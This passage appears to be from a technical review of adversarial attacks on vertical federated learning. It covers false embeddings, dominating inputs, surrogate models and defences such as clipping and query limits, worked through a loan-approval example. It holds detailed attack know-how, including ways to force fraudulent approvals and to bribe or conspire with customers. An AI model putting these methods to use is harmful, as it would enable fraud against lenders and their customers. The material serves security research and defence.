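The attacker knows only what an average embedding for the target looks like, and that average can also contain evidence for a third label. At moderate sizes, the honest agents' evidence stops the third label from winning, but a large enough factor outweighs that evidence. An attacker who knew the weights would avoid this by picking a direction that favours the target at every size.

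The length of the embeddings had little effect on the attack's success rate. The researchers varied the length from a quarter to four times the original, which was between 196 and 1,024 numbers depending on the dataset. In the linear calculation, length helped an attacker who could align thousands of small changes with the weights. Here the attacker enlarges a typical embedding as a whole, so the two results are consistent.

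Yao and colleagues tested a targeted attack on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They let the attacker corrupt two of seven agents and send up to 2,000 queries per image. The attack's success rate generally rose with $\beta$ until $\beta$ reached 0.3, and larger values made a negligible difference.

The linear condition suggests one reason the curve flattens. Each sample has its own minimum budget, $|s| / \|w_a\|_*$, and raising the budget only helps with samples whose minimum has not yet been met. Once the budget meets the minimum for most of the vulnerable samples, further increases add few successes. The search method may be another reason. It estimates the gradient by trial and error, so it can run out of queries before it makes use of a larger budget. This would fit with Yao and colleagues' finding that more queries generally raised the success rate.

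In either case, the server would have to keep perturbations well below 30% of the embedding's range to weaken this attack. The 30% figure comes from one dataset and one attack, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere.

### Clipping, normalisation and bounded activations

The simplest way for a server to impose a budget is clipping, which replaces any number outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of the interval. Suppose the bank clips every embedding in the loan model to $[-2, 2]$. Agent 3 can now add at most 2 to the score, so it can get a loan approved only if the other two agents' embeddings sum to more than $-2$. For the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$, agent 3 can raise the score only to $-1 - 1 + 2 = 0$, and the bank still refuses the loan. An applicant at $(-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ has an honest score of $-1.5$ and should also be refused, but agent 3 can raise the score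 to $-0.5 - 0.5 + 2 = 1$ and get the loan approved.

Clipping to the tighter interval $[-1, 1]$ blocks more attacks. Agent 3 can then raise the second applicant's score only to 0, and the bank still refuses the loan. But the tighter interval also discards information from honest agents. The applicant with the recent default, at $(-5, 1, 1)$, now scores $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$, so the bank approves the loan even without an attack. Under the wider interval, this applicant scored 0 and was refused.

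The server could reduce this drawback by training the top model on clipped embeddings. The bottom models would then learn to encode a default within the allowed interval, perhaps by reserving its lowest value for such cases. However, if the top model must let a single honest agent veto a loan, a dishonest agent in its place could do the same.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes two ways of clipping a vector in horizontal federated learning, and both can also be applied to an embedding with many numbers. Clipping by value cuts each number separately, while clipping by norm shrinks the whole vector if its norm is above the threshold. With a threshold of 3.25, the vector $(6, 2.5)$, whose norm is 6.5, becomes $(3.25, 2.5)$ under clipping by value and $(3, 1.25)$ under clipping by norm. Clipping by norm preserves the direction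 of both honest and false embeddings, so it reduces the size of the attacker's chosen pattern but doesn't change the pattern itself.

The same study sets its threshold to the median norm of all participants' updates, which malicious participants cannot control as long as most participants are honest. This method is poorly suited to vertical learning because one agent's embeddings may naturally be ten times as large as another's, and if one of two agents is malicious, there is no honest majority. The server has to set each agent's threshold from that agent's own past embeddings.

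It also matters who does the clipping. In *Flexible Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Adaptive Feature Embeddings* (2023), each agent clips its own embedding $h$ to a norm of at most $t$ before sending it:

$$h \leftarrow \frac{h}{\max(1, \|h\|/t)}$$

The formula limits the size of embeddings to protect privacy. The agents add noise to hide individual records, and the amount they need depends on how large an embedding can be. A dishonest agent can skip this step, so the formula limits an attacker only if the server applies it again to the embeddings it receives.

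Normalisation goes further and gives all embeddings, even small ones, the same norm. This removes any benefit from amplification, but also any information that honest agents convey through size. In the loan model, where each embedding is a single number, normalisation leaves only the sign. The decision becomes a majority vote, and the applicant at $(-5, 1, 1)$ gets the loan by two votes to one. Embeddings with many numbers lose less information, because most of it can be in their direction.

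Many bottom models already contain a form of normalisation. Several that Yao and colleagues attacked end with batch normalisation, which rescales each number using its average and spread in the training data, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The attack still worked because the attacker alters the embedding after these steps. But a server that knows an agent's model ends in a ReLU can reject negative numbers. This would stop the feature-flipping attack almost completely, since flipping makes positive numbers negative, though an attacker could still send very large positive numbers.

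A bounded activation is a function that levels off at both ends, which the server applies to incoming numbers as a form of soft clipping. For example, $2\tanh(h/2)$ stays between $-2$ and 2, but it also shrinks moderate values. An honest $-1$ becomes about $-0.92$, so the two honest agents together contribute $-1.85$ for the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$. If agent 3 sends 4, it becomes 1.93, and the score is about 0.08. The bank approves a loan that hard clipping at the same limits would have refused, because, compared with hard clipping, the function reduces the honest agents' total more than the attacker's contribution.

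### Recent tests of size limits

Liu, Lou and colleagues tested a size limit against their own attack. Once the model has stabilised in training, the server records the largest Euclidean norm among each agent's embeddings. At prediction time it replaces any embedding that exceeds its agent's record. The results varied greatly across four image datasets:

| Dataset | Success without the check | Success with the check |
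|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 86.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 85.1% | 36.5% |
| CINIC-10 (colour photos) | 88.5% | 62.8% |

The researchers attribute the weaker results on colour photos to more varied honest embeddings, some of which have large norms that raise the threshold. Averaging probably helps the attacker too. If two honest embeddings are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, the largest norm is 3, but their average, $(1.5, 1.5)$, has a norm of only 2.12. The attacker can amplify it by a factor of about 1.4 without exceeding 3. If both embeddings were $(3, 0)$, the attacker could not amplify the average, because its norm would already be 3.

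Even the result on MNIST may overstate how well the defence works. The threshold is the largest norm that the attacker sent in training, so the attacker can work it out from its stored embeddings. It could then choose an amplification factor just small enough to pass. That would weaken the attack, but probably not to 0.1%.

A server can tighten the threshold, but it will then flag more honest embeddings because they vary naturally. Yousefi and Debroy studied a device that runs the early layers of an image classifier and sends the result to a server over a noisy channel. The noise came in occasional sharp spikes, and even the level they called severe lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.57%. Noise had a much larger effect on a detector trained to recognize normal embeddings and flag any that were too far from them. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.4% on a clean channel to 30.1% on a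 noisy one. At these rates, a bank that handles 10,000 honest applications a day would see its daily false alarms rise from 40 to about 3,000.

A strict limit may also miss attacks that do not need a large perturbation. Huang and colleagues tested their distance-penalised attack in a two-party system, and accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points across four datasets. On credit-card fraud, it fell from 97.97% to 48.64%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Three existing detectors that look for statistical differences in the embeddings found on average only 29% of the false embeddings.

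## What an attacker must know to find a harmful embedding

A large magnitude budget doesn't help an attacker that doesn't know which direction to change the embedding. Each embedding in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues has 16 numbers. Choosing whether to raise or lower each one gives 65,536 combinations, half of which would push a linear model's score the wrong way. The attacks differ mostly in what information they use to find a good combination. Those from 2021 and 2022 relied mainly on detailed responses from the server. Several published since 2025 need only the predicted labels, or no responses at all.

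### Full gradients

An attacker with full gradients knows the top model and the embeddings that every other agent sent for the applicant. It can run the whole search privately, so the server receives only the final embedding.

An ordinary agent has neither piece of information. It received gradients during training, but those were for past customers and pointed toward the true labels. A stolen copy of the top model would be enough if the model were linear, because the best direction would then be the same for every applicant. In a neural network, the best direction can depend on what the other agents send. The attacker would need access to the server to see this, and with that much access could probably change the prediction directly. White-box attacks are most useful to defenders, who can run them on their own systems to estimate the worst case.

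### Returned probabilities

If the server sends the agents each label's probability, an agent can learn a lot without seeing the top model. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues proposed two attacks of this kind in a paper they revised in 2024.

Their replay attack reuses the embedding of a past customer whom the model placed in the desired class with high confidence, such as a probability above 0.9. This takes no search and no extra queries, but a real customer's embedding may be too weak. In the loan model, even a perfect payment record gives agent 3 an embedding of only $+1$, and the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ needs more than $+2$.

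The generation attack searches for a stronger embedding. It starts from all zeros and tries to reduce the loss

$$\ell(v) = \max_{j \ne t} F(v)_j - F(v)_t$$

where $v$ is the false embedding, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $F(v)_j$ is the probability the server returns for label $j$. The loss is negative once $t$ is the most probable label. The attacker cannot differentiate $F$, so it estimates the slope by finite differences, changing one number at a time and querying the server twice:

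$$g_i \approx \frac{\ell(v + c\,e_i) - \ell(v - c\,e_i)}{2c}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $c$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The attacker subtracts $g_i$ from the $i$-th number, then picks another number at random and repeats. If the estimated slope is tiny, the attacker scales it up to keep the search moving.

In the loan model, the attacker, agent 3, starts with an embedding of 0 while the other two agents each send $-1$. If the attacker sends 0.01, the server returns an approval probability of 12.03%, and if it sends $-0.01$, the server returns 11.82%. The difference between the two losses, $-0.0042$, divided by 0.02 gives a slope of $-0.21$, so the attacker raises its embedding to 0.21. After seven such updates, which take 14 queries, the embedding is about 2.47 and the bank approves the loan.

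A real bank is unlikely to answer 14 queries about one applicant. Qiu and colleagues point out that people can often apply for a loan only once in a given period, so the attacker has to prepare the embedding in advance using other customers. It collects customers whom the model rejects with high confidence and draws one at random for each update to the embedding, which therefore has to work against many different honest embeddings. When the paying client applies, the attacker sends the stored embedding once.

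The attacker prepares a separate embedding for each pair of source and target classes, such as "refuse" and "approve". A single embedding that moved every sample to the target class would have to overcome the evidence for all the other classes, which Qiu and colleagues consider too hard without true gradients or control of all the features. In the loan model, using confidently classified customers makes sense because an embedding large enough to reverse strong refusals also reverses weak ones.

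Preparing in advance moves the queries to other customers without reducing their number, and the server still has to answer hundreds that contain false embeddings. Qiu and colleagues allow 300 iterations, or 600 queries, for each embedding. A system with two labels has two source-target pairs, but one with ten labels has 90, and covering them all would take 54,000 queries at that rate.

### How much of the data the attacker needs

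Qiu and colleagues tested the attacks mainly in two-party systems. They used eight public datasets: company bankruptcies, advertisement clicks, film reviews, handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of colour photos (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), facial expressions and Android apps. They split tables by column, images along a vertical line and reviews by words, and gave the attacker 10% to 90% of the features.

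With honest training, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on the bankruptcy, click and film-review data once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than 50% of the features for considerable success. With 50% of the features on CIFAR-10, the generation attack succeeded on nearly 60% of samples and the replay attack on about 30%. On the facial-expression data, the generation attack reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features.

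The researchers attribute the gap between tables and images to how complete each party's features are. Splitting a table keeps every attribute whole, so the attacker may hold one that decides the outcome, while splitting an image of a digit leaves the attacker with only half the digit. For facial expressions, they point to the model, which classified only about 60% of test images correctly. A model that often misclassifies real images of a class will also often misclassify embeddings crafted to imitate that class.

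The number of labels could also explain part of the gap. The three datasets on which the attack needed the fewest features all have two labels, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten. According to Qiu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 has the same photos as CIFAR-10 but sorts them under 100 labels. Every attack weakened on CIFAR-100 when the attacker held less than 70% of the features. Since the attacker's photos are just as incomplete in both datasets, the extra labels must have made the attack harder.

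Success also depends on the pair of classes. With 30% of the features on CIFAR-10, the generation attack turned "horse" into "deer" 87.23% of the time but "horse" into "automobile" 0.01% of the time. It generally did better when both classes were animals or both were vehicles. An embedding made to turn "dog" into "cat" sometimes produced "deer", which would satisfy an untargeted attacker.

More queries helped only up to a point. On the bankruptcy data, 200 queries were enough for almost 100% success. On CIFAR-10, success rose until about 1,000 queries and then levelled off, probably because the attacker's features had too little influence on the prediction.

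Qiu and colleagues then tested two defences against a stronger attacker that had also tampered with training. The first, an input transformation, normalised each party's embedding. It cut the generation attack's success on MNIST from 85% to 0% when the attacker held 30% of the features. On the bankruptcy data, success fell from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. But the attacks still worked when the attacker held more than half of the features.

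Normalisation may have worked mainly by making the attacker's slope estimates inaccurate. If so, harmful embeddings still exist, and an attacker could find them without those estimates. Qiu and colleagues suggest preparing the embedding on a different model or using a heuristic search, but they tested neither against normalisation.

The second defence was dropout, which randomly sets some of the top model's internal values to zero. It barely affected the attacks on the bankruptcy and click data, and the replay attack worked better at the highest dropout rate. Dropout nearly stopped the generation attack on the image datasets, but the model's accuracy also fell rapidly, and a model that guesses almost at random is useless even if it is hard to manipulate.

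### Probabilities and graph data

Some agents hold graphs, which record relationships as well as features. For example, a bank might link two customers if one has paid the other. The bottom model is then a graph neural network, which computes each customer's embedding partly from the customers linked to them. An agent can change a customer's embedding by adding or removing a link.

*Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attack on such systems. The attacker knows the structure of the top model but not its parameters, and can query it for probabilities. It first trains a small network to guess the other agents' embeddings, and adjusts the guesses until they produce the same probabilities as the real embeddings. It then uses the guesses and the returned probabilities to train a surrogate model (also called a shadow or proxy model) that imitates the top model.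 The attacker can calculate the surrogate's gradients, which show which change to its own embedding would do harm. Finally, it looks for the one link in its own graph whose addition or removal brings its embedding closest to the harmful one.

In a two-agent system, changing one link per target lowered accuracy on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, from 71.9% to 43.5%. Adding a random link to a paper from another class lowered it only to 66.3%. The attack was weaker on a densely linked network of political blogs, where one link makes less difference. It generally weakened as the number of agents grew, and on Pubmed, a larger citation network, it almost failed with six agents.

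To test a guess in the first step, the attacker must submit a complete joint embedding to the server, but an agent can normally fill in only its own part. The researchers also admit that the frequent queries are "expensive and detectable".

In 2024, Chen and colleagues addressed the query problem with an attack called NA². The attacker requests probabilities from the server once and trains a surrogate model on them, using only its own data. They compared NA² with a genetic algorithm, which improves a false graph by trial and error. On the same targets in the Cora dataset, NA² succeeded on 51%, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 9% and made about 180 queries per target. However, one request can return probabilities for many records, so a server that counts individual answers would record more than one.

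NA² also outperformed *Graph-Fraudster*, but its attacker knows the labels of the training records and alters its own training data to make the top model rely on it more. The last column below gives the success of the same link-changing method without the altered training data:

| Dataset | *Graph-Fraudster* | NA² | Without altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40% | 52% | 17.2% |
| Citeseer | 51% | 86% | 28.5% |
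| Pubmed | 69% | 90% | 52.5% |

NA² needs far fewer queries than the older method, but most of its success comes from tampering during training. An attacker that didn't tamper would have done worse with NA² than with the older method on all three datasets.

### A few labelled samples

An agent that knows the true labels of a few customers can train a surrogate without any answers from the server. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 1% of the training labels, which on CIFAR-10 meant 50 images per class. So few examples make a poor training set, so they enlarged it with mix-up, which blends pairs of samples:

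$$x_{new} = \lambda x_u + (1-\lambda) x_v, \qquad y_{new} = \lambda y_u + (1-\lambda) y_v$$

Suppose $u$ is an approved customer, $v$ is a refused one, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The new sample then lies between $u$ and $v$ and has the label "70% approved". After training, the attacker adjusts its embedding until the surrogate gives the target label a probability close to 1.

The surrogate uses only the attacker's features. In the loan model, agent 3 could learn that higher values of $h_3$ go with approval, but not that this applicant needs a value above 2. The attacker therefore makes its evidence as strong as it can and hopes it outweighs the other agents'. The generation attack performed worse than it did with returned probabilities, but remained effective when the attacker held more than half of the features, or 30% in tasks with two labels. This attacker had also tampered with training, so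 the results don't show how well the attack would work with 1% of the labels and no tampering.

The "triggerless" attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues needs only one labelled sample per class and no tampering with training. On CIFAR-10, it usually succeeded even though the attacker guessed the labels of only about 21% of its stored embeddings correctly. An attacker evidently doesn't need to label every embedding correctly to find a direction that favours the target class. Giving the attacker up to 450 labelled samples per class made little difference.

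Researchers disagree about whether an agent could get even a few labels. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VTarbel*, call the assumption unrealistic because the label holder never shares its labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) assumes an agent can typically buy or negotiate for a small labelled set. *HASSLE* (2025) assumes the attacker can identify one training sample with the target label, perhaps by paying a customer it shares with the label holder.

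Bribing customers is the most plausible of these routes when the attacker needs only a few labels, because borrowers know whether they repaid their own loans, even if the bank guards its records well. A financial-technology firm would need one cooperative customer who repaid and one who defaulted, and it might be able to use two of its own employees. Collecting 1% of the labels in a large dataset without being noticed would be much harder.

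### Labelled data from another domain

*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu and Jiang, presents PGAC, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker uses labelled images from another source, such as product photos when the system classifies webcam photos, instead of server queries and training labels. These images must include all the classes in the system and can include others. The attacker must know which class in its images matches the one it wants the system to predict, but doesn't have to know which other classes overlap. The attacker also keeps the gradients it received in training.

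In the first stage, the attacker trains a surrogate, starting with its own bottom model. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict from an embedding whether an image came from the auxiliary set or the joint training set. At the same time, it trains the bottom model to make the discriminator fail. The embeddings then keep what identifies a mug but lose what distinguishes a product photo from a webcam photo, so labels learned on one set also apply to the other.

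Classes that occur only in the auxiliary images could mislead the surrogate, so PGAC estimates how often each auxiliary class appears among the training images and gives unlikely classes less weight. The attacker also trains the surrogate on the labels it predicts for the training images, and tunes it to produce gradients similar to those the server sent during training.

In the second stage, the attacker needs something to stand in for the other agents' data. It takes the auxiliary images, emphasises the regions that matter most for classification and makes copies at several intensities. With these "shadow inputs" $x_s$, it looks for a change $\delta$ to its own image $x_a$. Leaving out the weights and a penalty on size, it solves

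$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le 15} \; \ell\big(\tilde f_0(f_a(x_a + \delta),\, f_a(x_s)),\, y^A\big) + S(x_s)$$

where $\tilde f_0$ is the surrogate, $f_a$ is the adapted bottom model and $y^A$ is the target label. The term $S(x_s)$ measures how strongly the shadow input still affects the output. Minimising it makes the false input work whatever the other agents send, an aim that PGAC shares with Pang and colleagues' attack. The search takes 20 iterations.

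Liu and Jiang tested PGAC on three collections of images, with the features divided equally between two parties and 100 labelled auxiliary images per class. They compared it with adapted versions of two earlier attacks and with an attacker that had real labelled training data and the other party's test data:

| Attack | Office-31 | ImageNet-Caltech | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 99.85% | 97.73% | 92.85% |
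| PGAC | 95.60% | 93.83% | 89.44% |
| Pang and colleagues, adapted | 63.77% | 62.94% | 62.72% |
| Qiu and colleagues, adapted | 65.60% | 68.05% | 61.89% |

The adapted attacks had to use the same auxiliary images instead of the data they were designed for, and Pang and colleagues' attack also lost its access to the server. The comparison therefore shows that PGAC makes better use of images from another domain, as Liu and Jiang designed it to do. PGAC might not perform best if every attack had its usual information.

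With only 20 images per class, PGAC succeeded on 85.31% of the samples from Office-31, a dataset of everyday office objects. It also succeeded on 85.18% when the attacker held only 1.51% of the features and shared the system with 32 other feature-supplying agents and the label holder. This is surprising because an attacker with half of the features had less success in Qiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The two studies used different images, models and search methods, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference. Still, limiting an attacker to a small share of the features clearly does not guarantee safety.

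Only large amounts of noise on the training gradients stopped PGAC, and sending only the largest gradients hardly helped. A stricter scheme that combined both methods worked but reduced the model's accuracy to 61.38%.

The assumption about auxiliary data is realistic for photos, because large labelled collections are public. Liu and Jiang also suggest that an attacker on a medical system could use data from a larger institution that covers more diseases. The assumption is less realistic for loans, because the financial-technology firm would need another labelled dataset with columns like its own. PGAC's method of emphasising regions of an image also has no direct equivalent for a table.

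### Servers that return only labels or limit queries

The server could defend against attacks that rely on probabilities by no longer returning them. If the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", agent 3 would receive "refuse" for both 0.01 and $-0.01$. The estimated slope would be zero, so the generation attack would have no direction to follow.

Rounding the probabilities is a much weaker defense. If the server rounds to whole percentages, both queries return 12%, which again gives a slope of zero. But the attacker can use a larger step by sending 0.5 and $-0.5$. The server then returns 18% and 8%, and the estimated slope is $-0.20$, almost the same as before.

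Limiting queries also hinders the generation attack, but the limit would have to be strict to protect the bankruptcy model, because 200 queries were enough to attack it. A limit per applicant has no effect on its own, since the attacker prepares its embedding on many different customers. Such a limit would hinder Yao and colleagues' attack more, because that attack queries the same sample up to 2,000 times.

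| Attack | If the server returns only labels | If the server limits extra queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Weaker: confident samples are harder to find | Works |
| Generation | Fails as designed | Fails under a strict limit |
| *Graph-Fraudster* | Fails as designed | Fails under a strict limit |
| NA² | Works, often less well | Works with one request |
| Surrogate trained on 1% of labels | Works | Works |
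| Triggerless | Works | Works |
| PGAC | Works | Works |

NA² can work without probabilities because its attacker already knows the training labels, but probabilities help most when the attacker has guessed the wrong kind of model. When the surrogate and the agents' bottom models had the same design, Chen and colleagues measured 62% success on Cora with a surrogate trained on labels alone, compared with 65% with probabilities. In one case where the designs differed, success was 29% without probabilities and 68% with them.

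In *VTarbel*, Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no true labels and sees no probabilities. The attacker first behaves honestly on a varied selection of samples and records the label the server returns for each. It then adds new output layers to its own bottom model, trains them to predict those labels, and uses the gradients of this surrogate to alter its remaining samples. A limit on extra queries does not affect the first stage, which consists of ordinary predictions.

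The attacker doesn't have to wait long before attacking. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on labels from 10% of the test samples was 86.22% accurate, and using labels from all of them raised this only to 86.24%. Waiting also leaves fewer predictions to attack, since the attacker cannot change those already made. With one type of image model, *VTarbel* moved 90.39% of samples to the target label, compared with 49.62% for the best of four earlier attacks. In these tests the server also rejected embeddings that looked abnormal, and the earlier attacks were not designed to avoid this.

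A server could block *VTarbel* by returning nothing to the agents that only supply features, if its contracts with them allow it. This would not stop PGAC or the triggerless attack, because the attacker gathers what it needs from the server during training.

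## Embeddings that override every other agent

A dishonest agent can reuse one false embedding for every applicant if that embedding determines the outcome whatever the other agents send. In a paper first posted in January 2022, Pang and colleagues call an input with this effect an adversarial dominating input. Qiu and colleagues prepare embeddings for each pair of classes for a similar purpose, but each embedding only has to work on samples from one source class.

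Suppose the other two agents in the three-agent loan model always send numbers between $-2$ and 2. If agent 3 sends 3, the bank approves the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ but rejects an applicant for whom both other agents send $-2$, because the score is then $-1$. If agent 3 sends 5, the lowest possible score is $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$, so the bank approves every applicant.

### Two definitions of dominance

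Pang and colleagues first define dominance by how much the output still varies. Let $g(x_a^*, x_b)$ be the score that the whole system gives the target label when the attacker submits $x_a^*$ and the other agents hold the data $x_b$. The input $x_a^*$ is dominating if

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x_b}\big(g(x_a^*, x_b)\big) \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$, which here limits the variance of the output and has nothing to do with the size of the perturbation.

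Nobody can compute this variance exactly without a complete view of the other agents' data, so the experiments use a count. For $n$ of the other agents' records, the dominated share is

$$r(x_a^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(x_a^*, x_b^i) = y^A\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $y^A$ the label the attacker wants. An input counts as dominating if $r$ is at least 95%, or 99% under a stricter threshold.

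An input can pass the test on $r$ but fail the one on variance. When agent 3 sends 5, the bank approves everybody, so $r$ is 100%, but the probability of approval still ranges from 73% to 99.99%, depending on what the other agents send. When agent 3 sends 10, the probability never falls below 99.7%, and its variance is close to zero.

The count is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 97% of card purchases are legitimate, an agent whose data has no influence will appear to dominate the system when the target label is "legitimate". The variance test shows only that the output doesn't change, and the unchanging label may not be the one the attacker wants.

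### Why dominating inputs exist

The existence proof for logistic regression starts from the score $S = \theta_a \cdot x_a^* + \theta_b \cdot x_b$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the weights on each side's features. Once the attacker has fixed its input, the first term is a constant and only the second varies from customer to customer. Pang and colleagues approximate the distribution of $x_b$ by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves with means $\mu_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$. The score then also follows a mixture of bell curves, with means and variances

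$$\mu'_k = \theta_a \cdot x_a^* + \theta_b \cdot \mu_k, \qquad \sigma'^2_k = \theta_b^T \Sigma_k \theta_b$$

The attacker's input affects only the means, so it shifts the whole distribution of scores without reducing its spread. The spread shrinks when the server converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-S})$. This function is almost flat far from zero, so even widely spread scores there give nearly equal probabilities. As the attacker pushes the score toward minus infinity, the variance of the probability approaches zero, so for any $\epsilon$ above zero, some input meets the definition.

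The argument assumes that the attacker can submit arbitrarily large values and that at least one of its weights is not zero. Its conclusion holds for every distribution of customers, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and, for any fixed customer, goes to 0 as the attacker's term falls, so its variance also goes to 0. The proof uses a Gaussian mixture to get an explicit formula for the variance, and for categorical data it shrinks each bell curve to a spike on one record.

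The proof for split neural networks covers a top model with a single layer followed by a ReLU:

$$g = \max(0,\; w_a \cdot h_a + w_b \cdot h_b)$$

The ReLU is flat only below zero. An attacker who pushes the sum far down makes the output 0 for practically everybody, and the variance disappears. If the attacker pushes the sum up instead, the ReLU is linear and the other agents' contributions vary as much as before. The proof therefore shows that an attacker can set the target label's score to 0, which is the opposite of making that label win. To make it win, the attacker could set all the other labels' scores to 0 and keep the target's score positive. This is possible with a single layer if, for example, the labels' weight vectors on the attacker's embedding are linearly independent.

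Deeper top models have no such guarantee. In the earlier model where the server uses agent 3 only as a source of warnings, agent 3 can force a refusal for every applicant but never an approval. Pang and colleagues also note an exception in systems built from decision trees, where each agent holds some of the branching points. If a customer's path through the tree never reaches the attacker's branching points, the attacker cannot affect that prediction.

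### Limiting the change to a realistic range

An attacker that wants realistic inputs can use bounded mutation, which changes each feature by no more than its normal variance. Variance is in squared units, so the limit's strictness depends on how the agent scales its features.

The limit means the attacker can shift the distribution of scores only a certain distance, and the proof guarantees a dominating input only if the shift can reach the flat part of the curve.

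In the loan model, suppose each agent's numbers are spread evenly between $-2$ and 2, independently of the others'. Their variance is 1.33, and the limit lets agent 3 raise its number by at most that much. It can raise an honest $-1$ to 0.33, which secures approval against 58% of the possible pairs of numbers from the other two agents, and an honest 2 to 3.33, which secures approval against 98.6% of them. Agent 3 needs about 2.74 to pass the 95% threshold, which it can reach for the 15% of applicants whose honest number is above 1.4, but it can't reach the 3.43 needed to pass the 99% threshold for any applicant. Without the limit, it could secure approval for every applicant by sending 5.

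### How the attacker constructs one

The attacker starts from one of its ordinary records and looks for a change $\delta$ that works against a small collection of the other agents' records. For each record $x_b$ in the collection, it takes a step that reduces

$$\lambda_1 \left\| \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Var}(p)}{\partial x_b} \right\|_1 + \lambda_2\, \ell(p, y^A)$$

where $p$ is the system's output for the altered input together with $x_b$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The loss $\ell$ is small when the target label is likely. The other term is the saliency of the other agents, which measures how much the output would react to a small change in their data. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the spread of the probabilities across the labels, and the bars add up the absolute values of the derivatives. When there are only two labels, the attacker uses the derivative of the single probability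 instead. Under bounded mutation, the objective also has a penalty on the size of each step.

The loss and saliency terms each cover something the other misses. In the loan model, the saliency of agents 1 and 2 is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of approval. For the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$, it is 0.09 whether agent 3 sends its honest $-1$ or sends 5, because the resulting scores of $-3$ and 3 are equally far from the threshold. Saliency would be just as low if agent 3 forced a refusal, so the attacker needs the loss term to push the score toward approval. Once the score is above zero, raising it further also reduces the saliency term. When agent 3 sends 10, saliency is below 0.001.

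With a collection of 20 MNIST images, about 0.03% of the dataset, the method produced inputs that dominated 95% of the other agent's test images. So few images are enough because different records need similar changes. When Pang and colleagues rebuilt the changes from five basic directions, the resulting inputs still dominated over 80% of the other agent's inputs on MNIST and close to 100% on CIFAR-10. The method works less well if the collection is one-sided, for instance if all its records have the same label.

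### Results on six datasets

The experiments covered federated logistic regression, split neural networks and a system that answers questions about images. The main tests had two agents, each usually holding about half of the features. The logistic regression models used data on credit-card customers and vehicle types. The split networks used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE. For NUS-WIDE, one agent held the image features and the other held the text tags.

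The success rate is the share of the attacker's ordinary inputs that the attacker could turn into dominating ones. The table compares the black-box results, in which the attacker estimated gradients from the system's answers, with the share of ordinary inputs that dominated unchanged. The paper calls unbounded mutation "random", although the attacker optimises it.

| Dataset | Unaltered, 95% | Unbounded, 95% | Unbounded, 99% | Bounded, 95% | Bounded, 99% |
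|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 41.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.9% | 96.4% | 76.2% | 87.1% | 60.0% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 78.8% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 97.7% | 52.7% | 91.3% | 43.8% |

In the question-answering system, an image counted as dominating only if it determined the answer to every question about it, usually three to ten. The attack achieved this for 41.5% of images without the limit and 10.9% with it.

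The credit results probably overstate how effective the attack is. Only 5,000 of the 30,000 customers belong to the rarer class, so most predictions have the same label, and a quarter of the unaltered inputs already passed the 95% test. Inputs drawn at random passed it 52.7% of the time on the credit data, but never on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

The thresholds can also make the attack look weaker than it is. On MNIST, bounded mutation produced a dominating input in 33.9% of attempts, but the inputs from all attempts controlled the prediction for 85.8% of the other agent's images on average. An input with that success rate on loan applications would still be profitable for a company that sells approvals.

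Ordinary methods for misleading a classifier rarely achieve dominance. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that causes misclassification when added to many different images. Pang and colleagues made universal perturbations that fooled the MNIST system about 90% of the time, but none of the attacker's inputs with these perturbations dominated more than 95% of the other agent's inputs. With Pang and colleagues' own method, 33.9% did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because most universal perturbations are designed to cause any wrong label, while dominance requires one particular label. With a standard method for making adversarial examples, which considers one complete image at a time, 0.2% of inputs dominated on MNIST and 1.8% on CIFAR-10.

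Dominance assumes that every other agent is honest. If agent 3 sends 5 and agent 2 sends $-5$, agent 1 decides the outcome. When both agents in the two-party MNIST system sent dominating inputs, one prevailed in about 70% of cases and the other in the rest.

### Can the attacker plant records with the other agents?

To carry out the black-box attack, the attacker must know how the output responds to the other agents' data, which it cannot change itself. Pang and colleagues propose that it conspire with a few customers. In the loan example, the customers would register with the bank, tell the financial-technology firm what the bank knows about them, and supply a slightly altered version of each record, either by changing their details or by opening another account. The attacker recognises these customers by their identifiers and updates its false input whenever the system makes a prediction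 about one of them.

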